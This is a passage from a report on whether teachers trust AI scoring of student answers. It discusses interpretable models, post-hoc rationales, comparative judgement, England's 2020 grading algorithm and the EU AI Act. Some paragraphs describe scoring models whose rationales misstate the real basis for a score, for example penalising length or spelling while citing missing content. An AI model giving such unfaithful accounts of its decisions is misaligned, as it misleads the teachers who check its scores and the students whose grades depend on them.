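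How much a developer discloses also matters, but not in a consistent direction. Yeh, Cowit and Howley (2023), in *Designing for Student Understanding of Learning Analytics Algorithms*, taught 64 undergraduates about Bayesian knowledge tracing with an interactive website. One group also worked through four activities on the method's flaws, such as its failure to allow for forgetting. Another read a short summary of the same flaws, and a third learned nothing about them. The group that read the summary trusted the method least. It scored 92% on a test of the flaws, against 94% for the group that did the activities, so knowledge alone does not explain the difference in trust. This result is the opposite of Kizilcec's, in which a moderate amount of information was best for trust.

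### Readable rules against checked explanations

Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models applies most strongly to examinations. A student who appeals against a score that decides whether they graduate should get the real reason for it, but a rationale may give a different reason that sounds better. Unfaithful rationales can also hide a fault that affects thousands of scores. If a model marks down short answers while its rationales cite missing ideas, teachers could check the rationales one at a time without discovering the pattern. With ANALYTICSCORE, they could at least see that length is not on the list of ideas.

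One argument for explaining a more accurate black box is that a teacher can use a rationale to check a score even if the rationale doesn't faithfully describe how the model calculated it. The rationale only has to make a specific claim that the teacher can check. Suppose it reads, "The student does not state that pythons eat many kinds of prey." If the teacher looks at the answer and finds that the student did state this, the score is probably wrong. The fine-tuned black box in Kim and colleagues' comparison would also give the teacher fewer wrong scores to deal with.

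A teacher's check works less well when the rationale is true but irrelevant, and an unfaithful rationale is most dangerous when it passes that check. For example, a model may give an answer a 1 because of poor spelling, while the rationale is that the student left out the names of the foods. The teacher may confirm that the names are missing and accept the 1, although the rubric does not require them.

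Some models may make the choice unnecessary. Swamy also built InterpretCC, a model that picks a few features for each student and bases its prediction only on those. It used about a tenth of the 45 available features to predict whether students would pass each of four online courses. It was significantly more accurate than a black box in two of the courses and about as accurate in the other two. The test used structured data, on which Rudin expects readable models to do well, rather than written answers.

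In a survey, 56 teachers compared explanations from this version of InterpretCC with those from other interpretable models. They rated InterpretCC 3.8 out of 5 overall. The lowest rating, 3.2, went to a model that adds up a separate contribution from every feature. Teachers apparently preferred a short list of reasons to a complete account. None of the explanations came from a black box with SHAP or a rationale added, so the survey cannot show whether teachers would trust such explanations less.

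InterpretCC is also only partly readable, because a black box chooses the features, much as a language model assigns ANALYTICSCORE's labels. Even supporters of interpretable scoring therefore have to check the unreadable part by comparing its labels with those people assign.

Developers who add explanations to black-box models could do something equivalent. Before selling a tool, a company could take a few thousand answers, delete the passages the tool's rationales cite, and publish how often the score changes, along with how often it changes when random passages are deleted. It could repeat the test whenever it updates the model. It would also have to give teachers some deliberately wrong scores, with and without the rationales, and count how many they correct, because teachers may not read even a faithful explanation.

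For a weekly quiz that the teacher reads anyway, a black-box model's explanation may be enough to earn trust if it makes a few specific claims that the teacher can check. In a large examination, teachers may never read most of the answers, so the scoring rule has to be open to inspection before anyone uses it. A rationale written after each score does not allow that.

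## What else decides whether teachers adopt a scoring tool?

Teachers can fully understand a scoring rule and still not use the tool, perhaps because it takes too long to learn or because nobody they know recommends it. Kizilcec draws on studies of classroom technologies that disappointed their backers, including the One Laptop Per Child programme and free online courses. According to those studies, the causes were social, psychological and cultural, not technical.

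Kizilcec starts from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. According to this model, people adopt a technology if they think it is useful and easy to use, neither of which requires them to understand how it works. Kizilcec expects educators to adopt tools more readily if the tools fit into software they already use and help with laborious tasks such as grading. An endorsement from close colleagues, researchers or a reputable organisation can also raise trust. But in a study he cites, most educators saw the value of a new student evaluation system and still resisted it out of anxiety and mistrust.

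Kizilcec leaves open whether educators resist such tools because explanations are missing or because of algorithm aversion, though he wants developers to make the tools easier to understand either way. People tend to dislike algorithms more when a task seems subjective or calls for attention to the individual. If aversion is the main obstacle, teachers will probably resist a tool that marks personal essays more than they resist one that marks the panda question, however readable the scoring rules are. In *Explainable AI in education*, a report by a working group of the European Digital Education Hub, Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) strongly favour explanations but also write that most users don't yet know they need them. Teachers who have never thought to ask for an explanation are unlikely to reject a tool for lacking one.

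### Confidence and training

Viberg and colleagues surveyed 508 schoolteachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States about their trust in AI. They used multiple regression, which estimates how trust varies with each characteristic while holding the others constant. Teachers who felt more capable of using AI tools, and who understood AI better, saw more benefits, had fewer concerns and reported more trust. Trust also varied with geography and culture, but not with age, gender or level of education.

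This partly supports the idea that understanding builds trust, but it concerns understanding of AI in general. A teacher can know how language models work and still not know why one gave an answer a 1. The survey also can't show whether understanding or trust came first, since teachers who already like AI probably read more about it and practise more. More trust also does not mean better checking. In the Greek marking experiment, teachers who were confident with technology were among those who deferred most clearly to a harsh mark with an AI label.

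Training can at least change teachers' attitudes. In *Teachers' trust in AI-powered educational technology and a professional development program*, Nazaretsky, Ariely and colleagues (2022) trained school science teachers with an automated scoring tool called AI-Grader, using both invented and real data. They explained how the AI makes decisions, particularly compared with human experts, and how it can complement teachers' strengths without replacing them. Teachers' concerns fell and their trust improved.

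The comparison with experts may reduce algorithm aversion, since a teacher who learns that experts also disagree over a student's answer has less reason to reject a tool after one odd score. But the reassurance about being replaced is unrelated to how the tool produces a score. Because the teachers received both messages, their greater trust is not clear evidence that explanations alone increase trust.

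Nazaretsky and colleagues also conclude that agency is key to gaining teachers' trust. They say teachers should be able to review, change and, if necessary, override the AI's recommendations before students see them. They add that a tool should leave teachers free to design their own lessons around it, and that training should concentrate on specific tools that teachers think are worth the effort of learning.

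Teachers can have agency over a score without a readable scoring rule. Forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that being able to edit a black box's score before students see it may be enough.

### Three months with readable rules

Few studies have had working teachers use readable rules for longer than a typical experiment. One exception is *Explainable Fuzzy Learner Modelling and Learning Analytics for Human-Centered Teacher Decision Support* (Papachristou, Troussas and colleagues, 2026), in which 117 adult students and their four teachers used a system called the e-Teacher Assistant once a week for three months in a vocational course on computer networks.

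The system uses IF–THEN rules to estimate a student's level from exam performance and from how the student used an AI helper during the exam. For example, if performance is average and uncertainty is high, then the level is weak. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to a category, so a performance of 0.525 out of 1 counts as "average" to a degree of 0.83. Several rules can apply at once, and the system averages their results, giving more weight to the rules that fit better.

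Papachristou and colleagues deliberately hid these numbers from teachers and showed a short written explanation instead, such as one that described a student as scoring moderately but showing "elevated cognitive uncertainty". In this system, "uncertainty" is a measure of how long the student's conversations with the AI helper were and how far they strayed off topic. Like e-rater's "grammar", the term does not have its everyday meaning.

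The paper's own worked example illustrates how an explanation can go wrong even when the rules are readable. A student has a performance of 0.525 and an uncertainty of 0.35. The system applies the rule above with a strength of 0.75, and a default rule for average students with a strength of 0.50. The rules' outputs are 0.30 for "weak" and 0.55 for "average", so the estimate is

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.50 \times 0.55}{0.75 + 0.50} = 0.40$$

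If the estimate is below 0.45, the system labels the student "At Risk" and sends them back to the theory. But by the paper's definitions, an uncertainty of 0.35 is not "high" at all, and it is "medium" only to a degree of 0.25. If the rule requires high uncertainty, it should not apply, and the default rule alone gives an estimate of 0.55. If medium uncertainty is enough, as the example assumes, the rule's strength should be 0.25 and the estimate about 0.47. Either way, the student should get the milder label "Monitor" and extra practice, without being sent back to the theory.

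The error may be in the article rather than the software. Anyone with the definitions can find it in a few minutes, which is an advantage of readable rules. The teachers could not have found it, because their screen showed the sentence but not the sum.

The teachers introduced each topic themselves, reviewed it after the exam, and used the system's reports to decide whom to send back for more study. They could overrule its recommendations for more theory or more practice, but not its "At Risk" labels. All four strongly agreed that the system was useful and helped them monitor progress. One strongly agreed and three agreed that they understood its recommendations. The teachers valued the time it saved on routine monitoring, and two wanted it to better identify why students made errors.

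With only four teachers, these ratings are closer to an interview than to a measurement, and Papachristou and colleagues treat them that way. The questionnaire didn't ask about trust. No teacher used a black-box version for comparison, and the teachers may have liked the time saved, the class reports or the GPT-4o assistant that answered students' questions more than the rules. The results include how often students asked for help but not how often teachers overruled recommendations, so we can't tell whether the teachers checked the recommendations or simply accepted them. The teachers also rated the system as soon as the three months ended, before anyone could see whether they would keep using it.

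### Trusting the results instead of the rule

Christodoulou and Wheadon defend AI marking in *The black box of AI assessment* by arguing that people trust many things they can't explain, such as a thermometer, because the results hold up. They have a stake in the argument, since they are the director of education and the chief executive of No More Marking, which sells AI marking.

No More Marking uses comparative judgement, in which a judge decides which of two pieces of writing is better. Software combines thousands of these decisions into a scale. According to the company's *Can you find the AI howler?*, it moved to this method after having language models mark scripts directly. AI judges now make about 90% of the decisions and people make the rest, which is enough for people to see every piece of writing twice.

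Christodoulou and Wheadon offer three kinds of evidence that the scores are meaningful. The AI agrees with a human judge on 82–83% of pairs of creative writing, while two people agree on about 85%. The AI's scores for the same children correlate from one session to the next about as well as human scores do. Its scores also rise with age as earlier research would predict, quickly at first and then more slowly.

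The agreement figures are the strongest of these, but they somewhat understate the gap between the AI and a human judge. Suppose each pair has one better script, all pairs are equally hard, and judges make mistakes independently. Two people who are each right with probability $p$ then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.85 when $p$ is about 0.92. To agree with such a person 82.5% of the time, the AI must be right about 89% of the time. It would therefore pick the wrong script in about 11% of pairs, against 8% for a person. This gap might do little harm, because combining many decisions about each script makes random mistakes matter much less.

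Combining decisions doesn't remove a mistake that all the AI judges share. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that an AI could be perfectly reliable while measuring only length. Their other two kinds of evidence would not rule this out, because children write longer pieces as they get older, and a child who writes a lot in one session probably writes a lot in the next. In the University of Cambridge study of university essays, different AI systems agreed with one another more closely than with human markers, and they rewarded length and complex sentences. Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. But those systems gave marks directly, and comparing pairs may avoid some of their faults, such as squeezing every mark towards the middle.

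The human judgements are the main safeguard. If people see each script twice and make a tenth of the decisions, each script appears in about twenty comparisons. Over thousands of scripts, two human judgements per script should expose a fault that affects many students. They offer much less protection to one child with an unusual story. Christodoulou and Wheadon list unusual responses among their unsolved problems, along with attempts to trick the AI and the effect on teaching once pupils know that an AI is judging them.

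Christodoulou makes the fair objection to demands for readable rules that human markers may be black boxes too. Teachers have long accepted marks from examiners whose reasoning they never saw. But a teacher can question a colleague about a mark, which isn't possible with a position on a scale. A parent who asks why a story came 40th can be told only that the system usually agrees with people.

Evidence of reliability may also fail to persuade the people it is meant for. The German students in Lünich and Keller's experiment barely reacted to the accuracy figure under a decision tree, and the Belgian teaching assistants kept their own ideas of what GPT-4o was good at after hearing how accurate it had been. If Kizilcec is right about endorsements, teachers are more likely to rely on such evidence when a colleague or an exam board has examined it. Christodoulou and Wheadon do not report whether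 their figures changed any teacher's trust.

### A published rule that lost public trust

England's exam grades of 2020 are a warning for both routes to trust. When the pandemic closed schools, the government cancelled the summer exams, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without them. In each subject, schools sent Ofqual the grade that teachers thought each student would have got and a ranking of the students. For larger classes, Ofqual's model set aside the teachers' grades. It worked out how many of each grade a school should get and then handed them out in rank order. In outline, the share of a school's students who got a particular grade was

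$$\text{share} = C + r\,(Q - P)$$

Here $C$ is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. $Q$ is the share predicted from this year's students' earlier exam results, and $P$ is the share the same method would have predicted for the recent years. $r$ is the share of this year's students whose earlier results were on record.

As a made-up example, suppose 10% of a school's students got an A in recent years, $Q$ is 16%, $P$ is 12% and $r$ is 0.75. The share is then 10 + 0.75 × (16 − 12) = 13%, or about four students in a class of thirty. A later step adjusted grades nationally, but the core of the model is short enough to explain to a class.

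Ofqual published the method in a technical report of more than 300 pages on the day students received their A-level results. About 39% of those grades, which decide university places, were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual dropped the model and gave students the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

The formula's simplicity did not help, because its inputs had little to do with the student. In the invented class, the fifth-ranked student could not get an A, however good their work, since other people's past results set the limit. The model was not grounded by Kim and colleagues' standard, because nobody could point to anything in the student's work that explained the grade.

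The treatment of small classes was a second grievance. Statistics are unreliable for a handful of students, so for classes of about five or fewer Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which were generally more generous. Private schools have more such classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. The exception had a sound statistical reason, but it favoured students who were already better off.

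Teachers also lacked the kind of agency that Nazaretsky and colleagues recommend. They gave their judgement first, the model overrode it, and the grounds for appeal were narrow. Two days before the results, ministers promised that students could appeal using their mock exams. Ofqual then published the conditions for these appeals and withdrew them within hours.

We can't rerun 2020 without one of these features, so how much each one mattered is a matter of judgement. A secret formula with the same results would surely have caused protests too. Because the model was published, critics could show exactly how it could hold back a strong student at a weak school, so readability helped people distrust a model that deserved distrust. The case also counts against relying on overall statistics. One of the model's purposes was to keep national results close to those of earlier years, and it largely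 did, but that didn't help students who lost university places.

Ofqual's current position on AI leaves final decisions to people. *Principles of AI use in marking* repeats that using AI as the only means of determining a student's mark breaks Ofqual's regulations, and describes today's language models as black boxes whose outputs even experts struggle to explain. The rule against AI-only marking applies to the qualifications Ofqual regulates, not ordinary classwork.

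### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring as an example. Annex III of the Act covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes at every level of education, so it can include classroom scoring tools. Tools that do only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from this classification, unless they profile people. Companies may argue that a suggested score is only preparatory, but that is hard to defend if teachers usually accept it.

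For high-risk systems, the Act has three requirements that bear on trust:

- The company must design the system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits.
- People must be able to oversee the system. They have to be in a position to understand its limits, to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and to disregard or reverse its output. A school has to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
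- Someone whom a decision affects in a legal or similarly significant way can ask the school for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A final exam grade could well qualify, and a mark in a weekly quiz probably would not.

None of this requires an interpretable model. Bellas and colleagues note that the AI Act does not explicitly demand explainable AI. In *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*, Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck do find that the Act and EU data protection law together create a duty to give meaningful, fair and transparent explanations. But they assess SHAP and LIME, as well as interpretable models, as possible ways to meet it. A company could therefore sell a black-box model with good instructions, an override button and an explanation for each score.

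The harder legal question is whether an explanation is "meaningful" if it misdescribes how the model reached the score. With a scoring rule like ANALYTICSCORE's, a school could list the ideas the model found and the credit for each. The law does not require a readable model, but using one makes the duty to explain easier to meet. The explanation must also cover the decision itself. If a teacher really made that decision, having read the answer, they can give reasons that no software could supply.

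Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same date.

The postponement does not mention the separate chapter containing the right to an explanation, so read literally, that right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk also start in December 2027, so students probably can't rely on it before then.

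A system on the market before December 2027 is exempt from these protections until its maker significantly changes its design, and one intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A school that buys a scoring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the protections, although the tool might lose its exemption sooner if its maker regularly replaces the underlying language model.

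Schools that use AI already have a legal duty to improve their staff's understanding of it. Since July 2026, the law has required them only to take measures that support AI literacy, not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A school could meet this duty with a short course on the scoring tool, and teachers might finish it trusting the tool more without being any better at finding its mistakes.
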